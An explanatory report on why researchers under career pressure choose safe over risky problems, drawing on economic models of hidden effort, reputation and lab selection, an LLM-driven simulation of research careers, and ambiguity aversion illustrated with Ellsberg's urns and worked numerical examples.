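# Why scientists choose safe problems under career pressure, and what this means for new alignment researchers

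## What makes a research problem safe or risky for the person choosing it

Problem choice is a scientist's decision about what to work on next. Economists, sociologists and philosophers study it because it determines which questions get answered, and because many scientists believe that research careers reward caution too much. A researcher who must show results by a deadline has a reason to prefer a question that will yield some, even when another question matters more. The same worry comes up in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, though newcomers there face different career conditions.

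A doctoral student in the second year of a programme with four years of funding might have two problems to choose from. The first is to apply the supervisor's method, which already works, to a neighbouring class of cases that nobody has tried it on. This would take about a year and would almost surely produce a paper. The second is an open question that the student keeps coming back to. People in the field bring it up at conferences, but nobody knows how to attack it. An answer would change how the field thinks, but two years of trying might leave the student with only notes and no thesis chapter.

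The extension is a safe problem because it has a high chance of giving a publishable result in the time available. Like most safe problems, it builds on known work. The open question is a risky problem, with a substantial chance of yielding nothing publishable and some chance of an unusually valuable result. A problem is tractable if the researcher can make progress on it with their methods, skills and time, so tractability depends on the person as well as the problem. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, places problems on two axes, feasibility and interest, and measures feasibility by the expected time to finish, which varies with the researcher's skills and the laboratory's technology. The supervisor, who has decades of technical experience and no thesis to finish, might find the open question tractable. A tractable problem can still be unsafe, for instance if a rival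 group is six months ahead.

Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that an investor can lose money, whereas most failed research does no damage and leaves the field where it was. They compare the time and materials to the price of a lottery ticket. The comparison is fair for a field, which runs thousands of projects, but a student can attempt only one or two and may not be allowed another if the first finds nothing. Career pressure, meaning the need to show output by a deadline to keep or win a job, grant or place, makes finding nothing a personal loss.

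### Four ways for a project to go wrong

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) builds on Franzoni and Stephan's work and distinguishes several kinds of risk that the word "risky" covers.

Scientific risk is the chance that the result researchers want is not possible. Early work on cancer immunotherapy had high scientific risk because researchers doubted that they could find treatments that would attack cancer cells and spare normal tissue. Execution risk is the chance that the team cannot carry out the work. When laboratories set out in the late 1970s to make insulin with recombinant DNA, the basic techniques of gene splicing already existed and few people doubted that it was possible, but sequencing the gene, getting cells to express the protein and getting it to fold properly were all hard. The insulin work also had high competitive risk, the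 chance that a rival publishes first, since Genentech and the University of California, San Francisco were racing each other. Finally, peers may not value a result even when it is correct. Ignaz Semmelweis faced little technical difficulty in getting doctors to wash their hands in the nineteenth century, but he risked his career because his observations contradicted settled medical opinion.

Franzoni and Stephan use the IceCube observatory at the South Pole to distinguish scientific risk from execution risk, which are easy to confuse. IceCube looks for neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through matter almost undisturbed, by recording the faint light produced when one hits something in the ice. The team could estimate from earlier data how often a distant cosmic event would send neutrinos its way, but it was much less clear whether the instrument would work. Air bubbles in the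 ice scatter the light, and the original proposal assumed that the ice would be clear at a depth of around 500 metres. The clear ice was actually about 1,000 metres deeper, and by the time the team found this out, it had already put an early instrument into the shallow ice. The team then realised that the misplaced instrument was by far the most sensitive supernova detector on the planet.

A risky question is safer than its main aim suggests if work on it yields useful by-products. A student choosing a project should therefore ask what a failed attempt would still produce, and whether any of it could become a thesis chapter.

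The student's two options also carry different risks. The extension has little scientific or execution risk, but every other group with the same method can see the same gap, and reviewers may be unimpressed by the result. The open question has few competitors because nobody knows how to start. The student can roughly estimate the extension's odds of success from the supervisor's earlier papers, but nobody can estimate the odds for the open question, and people tend to treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

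### Novelty, risk and importance

In ordinary talk a novel project, a risky project and an important project are often the same project. They come apart quite easily.

Novelty here means how unusual a paper's combination of prior ideas or sources is. Running a standard statistical test on two public databases that nobody has joined before will produce a novel paper with almost no risk of failure, though the result may interest no one. A project can also be risky without being novel or interesting. Alon complains that many current projects are both difficult and uninteresting, partly because scientists assume that hard means good. An example would be a fourth attempt to get one more decimal place from an unreliable instrument when no theory depends on that digit.

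Franzoni and Stephan give the Cochrane review, which collects and jointly analyses the existing studies of a medical treatment, as an example of research that is important without being very novel or risky. Its author knows at the outset that the review can be finished and published, and doctors rely on the findings. Very large projects can also be nearly certain to succeed. When the Human Genome Project started in 1990, the available techniques were enough to guarantee eventual success. It was uncertain whether 15 years would be enough, but a working draft was ready within ten.

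Staying with one topic can also be risky, so counting how often scientists change topic is a poor way to measure the risks they take. James Allison, for example, realised in 1995 that a molecule called CTLA-4, which damps the immune response, could be a target for cancer treatment. Other immunotherapies then did badly, clinicians grew sceptical and drug companies lost interest. Allison kept working on the idea, through a small biotech company, until US regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

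Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewals of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that novel projects were renewed more often than others, while riskier projects were renewed less often by each of four measures of risk. A study that uses novelty as a stand-in for risk could therefore wrongly conclude that risky projects are more likely to be renewed.

### Tradition and innovation

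In a 1959 lecture, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the conflict between tradition and innovation its best-known name, the "essential tension". He was speaking at a Utah conference on how to identify scientific talent, where the usual view was that creative scientists free themselves from accepted opinion (Nye, 2016, *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*). Kuhn argued that even the greatest scientists intend almost none of their research to be revolutionary. They solve puzzles that their training has taught them to recognise. This work steadily extends what the field believes, and occasionally it produces anomalies that accumulate until the field can no longer ignore them. On Kuhn's account, the student who extends the supervisor's method is doing the kind of work that eventually leads to revolutions, although the student will probably not be the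 one to make them.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked what tradition does for the scientists who follow it, whereas Kuhn was interested in what it does for knowledge. *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (Bourdieu, 1991) describes science as a contest for recognition between people who start with very different amounts of it. Strategies of succession apply proven methods to problems that the field already accepts. Bourdieu calls them "safe investments" that promise a predictable career, provided that scientists keep their innovations within authorised limits. Strategies of subversion challenge the principles on which the established order rests. Bourdieu thinks that most scientists choose between these strategies by feel rather than calculation, because years in the field teach them what gets rewarded and they experience this as a sense of which problems are interesting.

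In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) argue that advancing in a career takes reliable output, which incremental work supplies, while high standing takes originality, which more often comes from risky work. The rarer kinds of contribution do draw more citations on average. A scientist who wants both a job and a reputation therefore has reasons to choose either kind of problem, but usually needs the job first.

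### The career ladder

An academic career usually starts with a doctorate, followed by one or more short research contracts ("postdocs") and, for those who stay, tenure or another permanent post. Each step toward a permanent post has its own time limit.

A doctoral student needs a thesis. FEBS Network's *Thinking as a scientist* advises new students to choose a question they can clearly answer within three to four years, because anything more ambitious is likely to fail. A postdoc needs papers in time for the next application, which may be due well before the contract ends. This penalises slow projects, even those likely to succeed. New laboratory heads nominally have more time, but they also have to raise money. In American biomedicine this generally means winning an R01, the NIH's standard research grant, which Azoulay and Greenblatt call a requirement for keeping a laboratory going over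 the long run. If they fail to get outside funding, the laboratory can close, and both they and their staff can lose their jobs.

Alon's advice follows the same progression by career stage, but he bases it on what each person needs to do good science. A beginning graduate student should have an easy problem, since quick positive feedback builds confidence, and can take on something more interesting next. Postdocs have little time, so they need problems that are both feasible and interesting. A new laboratory head, who is choosing a field for ten years or more, may look for a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects. If scientists followed this advice, nearly all of them would start out cautious and become bolder, even if none were timid or faced bad incentives.

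Institutions' stated promotion criteria are best documented for senior posts. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, analysed the rules for promotion to full professor in 314 policies from 190 academic institutions and 218 policies from government agencies. The criteria vary a good deal by region. According to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’*, 73% of institutions in the Global South mentioned whether a candidate's journals are indexed, against 11% in the Global North, while 5% in the South and 54% in the North mentioned qualitative evidence of journal quality. "Publish or perish" is too coarse a description of these incentives, because counting indexed papers favours quick, safe projects more than reading the work does. Written policies are only a rough guide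 to what committees do, though, and most candidates for full professor already have a secure job, so the pressure on students and postdocs may be quite different.

### Why scientists might choose cautiously

Suppose that most people in the student's position choose the extension. At least four explanations would fit.

One possible reason for choosing safe problems is personal taste. Some people are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a surer reward to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff, and others enjoy work that they already know how to do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports scientists' ratings of research ideas generated by AI. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and seemed to favour ideas likely to succeed over surprising ones, which the study interprets as risk aversion. They risked nothing by rating an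 idea and had no deadline, so the ratings probably reflect taste more closely than a choice of thesis topic would. But the scientists also judged the familiar ideas to be more feasible, and they may have been right about what they could carry out themselves. If taste is the main cause, scientists should remain cautious even when career pressure eases, for example after tenure.

Scientists themselves tend to explain safe choices by incentives. On this account, a student who plays safe because of a funding deadline would happily attack the open question if the funding lasted eight years. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that tolerance for failure, time horizons and pay all shape how much risk people accept, on top of whatever preferences they start with. They add that if applicants think grant reviewers punish risk, they will propose safer projects whether or not the reviewers really do. The natural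 test is to change the rules and see whether the same people choose differently. But on Bourdieu's account, people who have spent fifteen years learning which choices are rewarded may keep the habit after the rewards stop, so caution after tenure could be a preference formed by earlier incentives.

Selection can produce the same pattern even if nobody changes their choices. Imagine 100 young scientists, half of whom pick safe problems with a 90% chance of a paper and half risky ones with a 30% chance. The safe half publishes 45 papers and the risky half 15. A reader of the journals would conclude that three quarters of scientists play safe, when only half do. If scientists also need a paper to get their next job, three quarters of those who get one will be safe choosers, and senior scientists will look more cautious than junior ones even though nobody has become more cautious. The numbers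 are invented, but the mechanism is real enough. Foster and colleagues warn that unconventional projects are more likely to fail and so go unpublished, and the lower renewal rates for risky grants would remove risk-takers in much the same way. Separating selection from incentives requires data that track individual scientists over time and include their failed projects.

The remaining possibility is that the safe problem is simply the better one. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, sets out a way of thinking about this that goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The worth of pursuing a project is its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost:

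PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

PW(R) is the "pursuitworthiness" of research project R, EEG(R) is its expected epistemic gain (the value of each possible outcome for knowledge, weighted by its probability) and C(R) is the cost of doing the work. The formula does not include career effects. Suppose the student's extension would be worth 10 units of knowledge, has a 90% chance of success and takes 2 units of effort. Its score is 9 − 2 = 7. Suppose also that answering the open question would be worth 100 units and that attempting it takes 4. If the chance of success is 5%, the open question scores 5 − 4 = 1, and the student should do the extension even with unlimited funding. If the chance is 20%, it scores 20 − 4 = 16, and choosing the extension looks too cautious.

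Fischer cautions against taking such scores literally, because they require measuring knowledge and effort in the same unit and listing every possible outcome with its probability, which is rarely possible in foundational research. The formula still helps show what people disagree about. Someone who calls the student's choice timid is implicitly claiming that the chance of success is closer to 20% than 5%, or that the answer is worth much more than 100. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty on risky grants is probably too large, but they accept that some extra scrutiny of risky projects may be justified.

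Career pressure also affects how risky a problem is. Fischer observes that a project that will take a long time to produce a significant result attracts fewer researchers, because it offers little hope of promotion or prestige, and that if too few join, the work may stop before it produces results. The student's chance of answering the open question therefore depends partly on how many other people can work on it without hurting their careers.

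## Economic models of why scientists play safe

Scientists largely set their own rewards. They referee each other's papers, sit on each other's hiring committees and decide whose work deserves attention. If these rewards make everyone too cautious, scientists could in principle change them. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers a reason why they don't. In its model, scientists' dislike of uncertainty about their own livelihoods is enough to keep such rewards in place, even though they don't dislike risky research itself.

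The model is what economists call a hidden-action or moral-hazard model. In the standard version, an employer sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort. The employer therefore has to pay for output, which depends partly on luck, so the worker's pay does too. In Gross and Bergstrom's version, the scientific community is the employer, and it rewards scientists with jobs, money and prestige. It sees their results but not their effort or the risks they took, because a CV lists publications but not hours worked or bold attempts that failed. Supervisors can see more, but Gross and Bergstrom argue that they mostly reward people according to what the wider field thinks of their results. The model does not cover very large projects, such as those in high-energy physics, where coordinating a huge team makes effort visible.

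### Why rewards for work penalise risk

When a project yields nothing publishable, the scientific community cannot tell whether the scientist tried something bold and was unlucky or spent two years doing very little. It therefore has to give greater rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't, or nobody would have a reason to work. But this puts scientists who choose risky projects at a disadvantage, because those projects fail more often.

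The scientific community could restore the incentive to take risks by rewarding the most valuable results very generously, since these come disproportionately from risky projects. But a scientist's livelihood would then depend even more on luck. Scientists don't want that, and because they set the rewards, they choose a more even scheme, which makes science more cautious.

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists play safe because the community cannot see how hard they work. If effort were visible, the community could give the same reward to everyone who worked hard, whatever they found. Scientists' livelihoods would then not depend on luck, so they would have no reason to avoid risky problems. They would take the most productive amount of risk, even if the community still could not see how risky their projects were.

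### A worked example

The model has five main quantities:

- r is the risk of a project, from 0 to 1. It equals the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even if the scientist works as hard as possible.
- e is the scientist's effort, also from 0 to 1.
- v is the value of the result to science, which is zero if the result is unpublishable.
- w is the reward that the community gives for a result of value v.
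- u is utility, meaning how much good the reward does the scientist.

The scientist chooses r and e to get the highest payoff, which is average utility minus the cost of effort. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r, with many small results and a few large ones (an exponential distribution). Average output per scientist, which they call productivity, is therefore

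s = er(1 − r)

Productivity is zero when every project succeeds (r = 0), because the results are worthless, and when every project fails (r = 1). It peaks at 0.25, when scientists work at full effort (e = 1) and choose problems that fail half the time (r = 1/2).

The scientist's cost of effort is 0.1e², and utility is the square root of reward. The square root represents the scientist's dislike of an uncertain livelihood. A guaranteed reward of 0.25 gives a utility of 0.5. An even chance of 0.5 or nothing has the same average reward but an average utility of only about 0.35.

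It helps to start with a simpler reward scheme than the one Gross and Bergstrom solve for. Suppose that reward simply equals value, so w = v. (The calculation for this case is the author's own.) The average square root of an exponentially distributed value with mean r is about 0.886√r, so the scientist's payoff is

0.886 × e(1 − r)√r − 0.1e²

This is largest at r = 1/3 and e = 1, where productivity is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222. A scientist who moved from r = 1/3 to r = 1/2 would raise productivity to 0.25, but their payoff would fall from 0.241 to 0.213. If utility were equal to reward instead of its square root, they would choose r = 1/2. So paying scientists exactly what their work is worth is not enough to get the most productive science from them if they care about a steady livelihood.

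Gross and Bergstrom let the scientific community choose any reward scheme, provided that total rewards do not exceed what society pays for the total output and that better results never earn less than worse ones. The scheme scientists would choose for themselves gives a productivity of about 0.203. A hypothetical planner who put scientific output first and scientists' welfare second could reach the full 0.25.

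The table compares the schemes. The bottom row and the productivity figures for the scientists' and planner's schemes come from Gross and Bergstrom. This report's author calculated the top row, the planner's payoff and the other entries in the scientists' row from Gross and Bergstrom's example.

| Reward scheme | Risk (r) | Effort (e) | Productivity | Scientist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equals value | 0.33 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
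| Scheme scientists choose | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.203 | 0.336 |
| Planner's scheme | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.261 |
| Equal pay, with effort and risk visible | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.400 |

Safer problems account for only about a third of the gap between productivity of 0.203 and 0.25, since productivity would be about 0.234 if scientists took a risk of 0.37 and worked as hard as they could. The rest of the gap comes from scientists working less hard. They take slightly more risk under the scheme they choose than they would if reward equalled value.

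The schemes also differ in how they treat scientists with the weakest results. Under the scheme that scientists choose, someone who publishes nothing gets about 0.07, a third of the average reward, and someone with a barely publishable result gets twice that. Under the planner's scheme, someone who publishes nothing gets about a tenth of the average, and someone with a barely publishable result gets no more than that. In this example, getting scientists to take the most productive risks means giving no credit just for publishing.

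Gross and Bergstrom doubt that such a planner could exist, since only specialists can judge what a discovery is worth, and a planner who relied on them would just pass on their collective opinion. They also think the model helps explain why funders who set up programmes for risky research still ask applicants what their last grant produced. The question discourages risk, but asking it may be a reasonable compromise for a community that can check only outputs.

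### What Gross and Bergstrom prove, and what they assume

Gross and Bergstrom prove that scientists will take less risk than would be most productive in one special case, where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of what gets published. The worked example is an instance of this case, but the proof does not depend on the example's numbers, only on some technical conditions.

It is more realistic to assume that hard work also makes results more valuable. Gross and Bergstrom have only a numerical example for this case. With effort e and risk r, the chance of publishing is √e(1 − r) and the average value of a publishable result is r√e, so productivity is still er(1 − r) and still peaks at 0.25. Scientists again choose too little risk and too little effort, and productivity is only about 0.174, according to an earlier preprint by Gross and Bergstrom. They expect the same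 pattern under most reasonable assumptions, but have found neither a general proof nor a counterexample. The pattern could fail if a very valuable result were strong evidence of both hard work and boldness, because one large prize would then encourage both, but they think this is far-fetched.

All scientists in the model are identical, and each does only one project. At r = 1/2, each has an even chance of ending up with nothing, whereas a scientist with four independent projects would have a one in sixteen chance. A doctoral student is closer to the one-project case than the head of a laboratory with six staff, so the argument should apply more strongly to people at the start of their careers. The model has no career stages or deadlines, however, so it cannot be used to estimate how much more strongly.

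Being able to give up on a project early would also help. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) borrows an ecological model of how animals forage. A researcher spends a fixed time on a discovery phase, learns what the project is worth, and then either develops it or drops it and starts another. Dropping a bad project loses only the time spent on discovery, so a researcher with many years ahead can try many projects. Gross and Bergstrom's scientists instead commit to a level of risk and effort at the outset. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) also drops this assumption, with a worker who secretly adjusts both as a project advances. The worker's effort rises, drops abruptly at a certain level of progress, and then rises again until the project is complete.

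Gross and Bergstrom also rule out paying more for a failure than for a modest success. They name a 2011 model of innovation incentives by the economist Gustavo Manso as the closest to their own. In Manso's model, a worker decides over two periods whether to explore an uncertain option. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) summarises his result as showing that getting the worker to explore may require paying for failure. No academic field seems likely to adopt that as a hiring rule, but a funder could come close by renewing a grant after an honest negative result.

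In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry, a former research scientist who is now director of strategy at the Research on Research Institute, makes several objections to the model. One is that it gives a null result no value, although a published one would save others from repeating the attempt. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that good scientists can often salvage something useful from a failed project. Counting these by-products would make risky projects look better to everyone.

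Curry also asks whether effort has to be hidden, since universities could track it through better line management and even reward it directly. This challenges a central assumption of the model, because the conflict between work and risk disappears once the community can see effort. Bergstrom answers, in an interview for Musser's *Risky Business* (2026), that scientists who billed their hours like lawyers might well take more risks, but that most academics, himself included, would hate it. On that view, the obstacle is how much scientists value their autonomy, and fields or institutes with closer supervision should produce bolder work.

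Finally, Curry suggests giving every researcher a guaranteed basic grant, enough for one postdoc or technician for ten years. In the model's terms, this raises the reward for finding nothing. It would make failure less frightening, but it would also weaken the incentive to work, unless someone checked on effort or researchers worked hard for other reasons. Many scientists do work for other reasons, such as curiosity, but the model leaves this out and treats effort as purely unpleasant. If curiosity alone kept people working, the community could be much kinder to researchers who fail than the model implies.

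### When reputation does not cause caution

*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) shows that scientists' fear for their reputations need not make them cautious, although this fear is a common and simpler explanation of caution.

In Lukyanov's model, a scientist's reputation is the probability others assign to the scientist being competent. In an invented example, a hiring committee thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of being competent. Competent people solve a certain risky problem 60% of the time and others solve it 20% of the time, so the candidate's overall chance of solving it is 40%. The committee's estimate should rise to 75% if the candidate succeeds and fall to 33% if the candidate fails. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% = 50%. A safe problem that anybody could solve also leaves the estimate at 50%. On average, then, the risky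 problem neither helps nor harms the candidate's reputation. This follows from the rules of probability, whatever the numbers.

The candidate's best choice depends on how much each extra point of reputation helps their career. If every point helps equally, the candidate has no career reason to prefer either problem. If each point helps less than the last, the candidate should choose the safe problem, and if each helps more, the risky one. A candidate either gets a job or doesn't, so when a job is at stake, the choice depends on the committee's hiring threshold. If the committee hires anyone it rates above 40%, the safe problem guarantees the job and the risky one gives only a 40% chance of it. If the committee hires only people it rates above 70%, the safe problem guarantees rejection and only the risky one offers a chance of being hired.

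Career pressure can therefore push people toward safer or riskier work, depending on whether they start above or below the bar. Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to play safe, until a student recently answered that someone almost certain to lose might as well gamble aggressively. This is one anecdote, but it matches what Lukyanov's model would predict for a job market with very few places. Fiercer competition seems to make people more careful mainly when they have a good chance of winning, although much of the talk about "publish or perish" assumes that it does so in general.

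Lukyanov also claims that scientists become more cautious as their reputation grows if each gain in reputation is worth less than the last. The proof does not establish this, and the claim is false in some cases. For example, once everyone is nearly certain that a scientist is competent, one failure hardly changes their opinion, so the scientist has little to fear from a risky project.

The other main result is that hidden failures can make the safe problem the better choice. So far the committee has learned about every success and failure. Suppose instead that a failed project has only a 50% chance of staying on the record, and that an unrecorded failure is worth nothing to the candidate's career. If career value equals reputation, the safe problem is still worth 0.50, but the risky one is now worth 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.40, so the candidate should play safe. Making failures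 visible removes this disadvantage, because a documented failure at least shows that the candidate did something.

Lukyanov's main practical example is the Registered Report, a format in which a journal approves a study's design in advance and then publishes the result whatever it is. If the theory is right, then after journals adopt the format, well-regarded authors should move towards risky designs more than others do, and a smaller share of the risky projects should succeed. Lukyanov sets out how to test these predictions but has no data. Gross and Bergstrom also expect Registered Reports to help in some areas, but they note that advance review may work against unconventional ideas, and that the format suits clinical trials and surveys better than mathematics or theory.

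The visibility result assumes that an unseen failure is worth nothing to the researcher. This fits a postdoc who needs something on the CV before the next round of applications, but not a professor who can quietly drop a failed project and keep the same reputation. For the professor, hidden failures make risks less damaging. Lukyanov also notes that the results can reverse if safe work is itself very informative about competence. A student who carries out an extension unusually well may impress a committee more than one whose bold idea only partly worked.

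### Selection among laboratories

Scientists respond to rewards in these models, but not in O'Connor's (2018) *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, where each laboratory has a fixed style, conservative or risk-taking. The mix of styles changes only because some laboratories train successors and others close.

O'Connor starts each simulation with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative laboratory's projects succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit. A risky success earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the simulation, but most risk-taking laboratories rarely succeed, some never do, and even the best succeed less often than a conservative laboratory. In each round, the laboratories carry out their projects and accumulate credit. The simulation then draws a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It draws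 a second sample, and the laboratory with the most credit founds a new one of the same style. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of settings.

In O'Connor's simulations, selection often favours risk-takers, even when risky work earns less on average, though it would remove them in a simple contest over who has published anything. In one set of simulations, a risky success is worth 7 units, and the success rates of risk-taking laboratories range from zero to 18%. The average risk-taking laboratory earns about 0.36 units per project, less than half the 0.8 that a conservative one earns. But the best risk-taking laboratory earns 1.26, and the laboratories with the most credit reproduce by placing their students. Fiercer competition strengthens the effect because fewer laboratories, only those at the top, can place students. O'Connor uses this result to question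 the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition for jobs makes science more conservative.

The advantage depends on students inheriting their supervisor's success. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but a student of Einstein cannot count on doing what Einstein did. When O'Connor's model gives risk-takers' students a new success rate at random, students from the best laboratories do no better than the average risk-taker, and conservative science tends to take over. This fits the doctoral student choosing between an extension and an open question quite well, because the supervisor has a method to hand down for the extension and nobody has a comparable one for the open question.

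O'Connor presents the model as a demonstration of what could happen and does not fit it to data. Its laboratories last long enough for a rare large success to make up for many failures. O'Connor notes that real young researchers often have to publish on their own within a short time to get a job, which might favour dependable work. Adding such a deadline to the model could reverse the finding about competition. Still, the model describes another way a field could become conservative without anyone in it becoming more timid.

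### A simulated research community

*Science Utopia* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates careers in much more detail, using language models in place of equations. The simulated researchers choose topics, submit papers, review each other's work, apply for grants and leave when their budget runs out. "Explorers" tend to move into distant topics, "exploiters" stay with what they know, and "cautious explorers" try new topics close to their expertise. All start with the same funding and reputation, and the simulation follows them for ten years.

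Conferences accepted 29.8% of the explorers' papers, 37.2% of the cautious explorers' and 39.2% of the exploiters'. By the tenth year, 41.1% of explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of each of the other groups. Explorers were also less likely to write a paper that ranked in the most cited tenth of its cohort. Papers far from their author's recent work were accepted less than half as often as those closest to it (21.8% against 48.0%), but the distant papers that were accepted received about twice as many citations.

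Exploring appears to be bad for a career in the simulation by Jin and colleagues, but this is weak evidence about people. Jin and colleagues assigned the strategies, so the simulation cannot show why anyone would choose one. Every researcher, reviewer and grant panel runs on the same language model, Qwen3-32B, so a quirk in how the model rates unfamiliar work would affect every decision. The standard conference accepts 30% of submissions whatever their quality, and reviewers are instructed to give most papers low scores. The rate at which researchers drop out depends on the prices Jin and colleagues set, such as 10 units for each year of a project and 20 units for a grant.

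The simulation also leaves out the risk that the other models are about, which is that a researcher could spend two years on a question and find no answer to publish. The artificial researchers do no research, and when one finishes a project, it submits a real computer science paper from the relevant year as its own work. An explorer's paper can still be rejected, but the explorer always has one to submit.

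## Ambiguity aversion, or avoiding problems whose odds are unknown

The scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's model know exactly how likely a project is to fail. The doctoral student has only a rough idea of the extension's chances of success, and could put the open question's chances at 5% or 40% with no good reason for either number. Economists call this situation ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones, and it could lead the student to choose the extension even without a deadline, and even if the student did not mind ordinary risk.

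### Ellsberg's urns

The standard demonstration comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is that colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked would rather bet on the first urn than the second, both when betting on red and when betting on black.

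Each choice seems natural, but no single belief about the unknown urn fits both. Let p be the person's estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn to bet on red implies that p is below 0.5, while preferring it to bet on black implies that 1 − p is below 0.5, so p is above 0.5. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. A person who thought red and black were equally likely in the unknown urn would be indifferent between the urns, however much they disliked risk.

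Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour to both bets, which should make no difference to which one people prefer. Switching preference breaks a rule in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, then the leading account of rational choice under uncertainty. In that theory, a rational person acts as if they had a definite probability for every event.

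### Judging a problem by its worst plausible odds

People who cannot settle on one probability may still have a range in mind. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that they work out an option's average payoff under every probability they consider possible, and judge the option by the lowest:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], for P in C

Here f is the option, u is the utility of each outcome, C is the set of probabilities that the person considers possible, and E_P is the average utility if P is the true probability. The worst case for a bet on red or black from the unknown urn is that it contains no balls of that color, so the person prefers the known urn for either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler (final version published in 1989) prove that people choose in this way exactly when their preferences meet a short list of conditions. One condition is that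 they like hedging, meaning that if they value two options equally, they value a mixture of the two at least as much.

To apply the rule to research problems, suppose a student can attempt one of two problems that are equally valuable to solve. Problem A has a known 30% chance of success, and problem B's chance is somewhere between 10% and 60%. A student who averages B's range evenly gets 35% and chooses B, but one who looks only at the worst case compares B's 10% with A's 30% and chooses A.

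Most people are probably somewhere in between. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving the worst case a weight w and the best case the rest, which values B at

0.10w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 − 0.50w

This equals A's 0.30 when w is 0.6. Averaging evenly means w is 0.5, so a student needs to be only a little more pessimistic than that to switch from B to A. Ellsberg's own rule averages a person's best guess with the worst case, giving the guess more weight the more they trust it. If the best guess for B is 35%, the student takes B only when the guess gets a weight above 0.8.

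### More than one attempt

A researcher with several attempts can learn about B by trying it. Suppose A and B are now two families of problems, and B requires a new method. If the method suits the area, it works 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, it works 10% of the time. A sceptical researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that it doesn't suit the area. B's chance of success is therefore 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%, so with a single attempt the researcher should choose A.

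If the researcher has more than one attempt, they can try B once, stay with it if it works and otherwise switch to A. A success would raise the chance that the method suits the area from 30% to 72%, and B's chance of success from 25% to 46%. Each later attempt therefore has an average chance of success of 0.25 × 46% + 0.75 × 30% = 34%. Compared with always choosing A, the researcher's chance of success is 5 percentage points lower on the first attempt and 4 points higher on each later one.

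| Attempts | Average successes, A only | Average successes, B first | Chance of at least one, A only | Chance of at least one, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 51% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 83% | 82% |

Someone on a two-year contract may have time for only one attempt, and by the time they know whether B's method works, they have to leave. Even on a longer contract, a researcher who needs just one paper to get the next job should choose A however many attempts they have, because trying B first helps only after a success, when they already have the paper. The head of a laboratory with five students can learn from the first student's attempt and assign the other four accordingly, but the first student may end up without a paper.

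A researcher who judges strictly by the worst case will never try B, even with a whole career ahead, and so will never find out whether the method works. Real people seem to share some of this problem. In *Shunning Uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) had people bet repeatedly on the colours of poker chips drawn from bags. Many avoided the bags with unknown contents and gave up significant expected winnings, because they overlooked what a first draw could teach them. Explaining the best strategy to them hardly helped. Direct experience may work better. In *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, Ert and Trautmann (2014) found that letting people sample an option's outcomes before choosing reversed their usual preferences. The closest equivalent to this sampling in research is a pilot study.

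### High risk and unknown odds in grant review

Franzoni and Stephan distinguish high-risk projects from projects whose odds nobody can state. They imagine a reviewer who gives each of two proposals a 20% chance of success. One uses a method that has worked in about 20% of past cases. For the other, the reviewer has no evidence about the odds and is guessing. If the results would be equally valuable, the two proposals have the same expected value, but most people would prefer the first. The second isn't necessarily riskier, and it might turn out to be quite easy, but it is too early to know.

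The odds of success are often unknown in new fields and first explorations. They can be unknown in older fields too, because many failed attempts go unpublished and nobody can count them. When Francis Halzen proposed looking for neutrinos in polar ice, any number reviewers put on the project's chances would have been almost pure guesswork.

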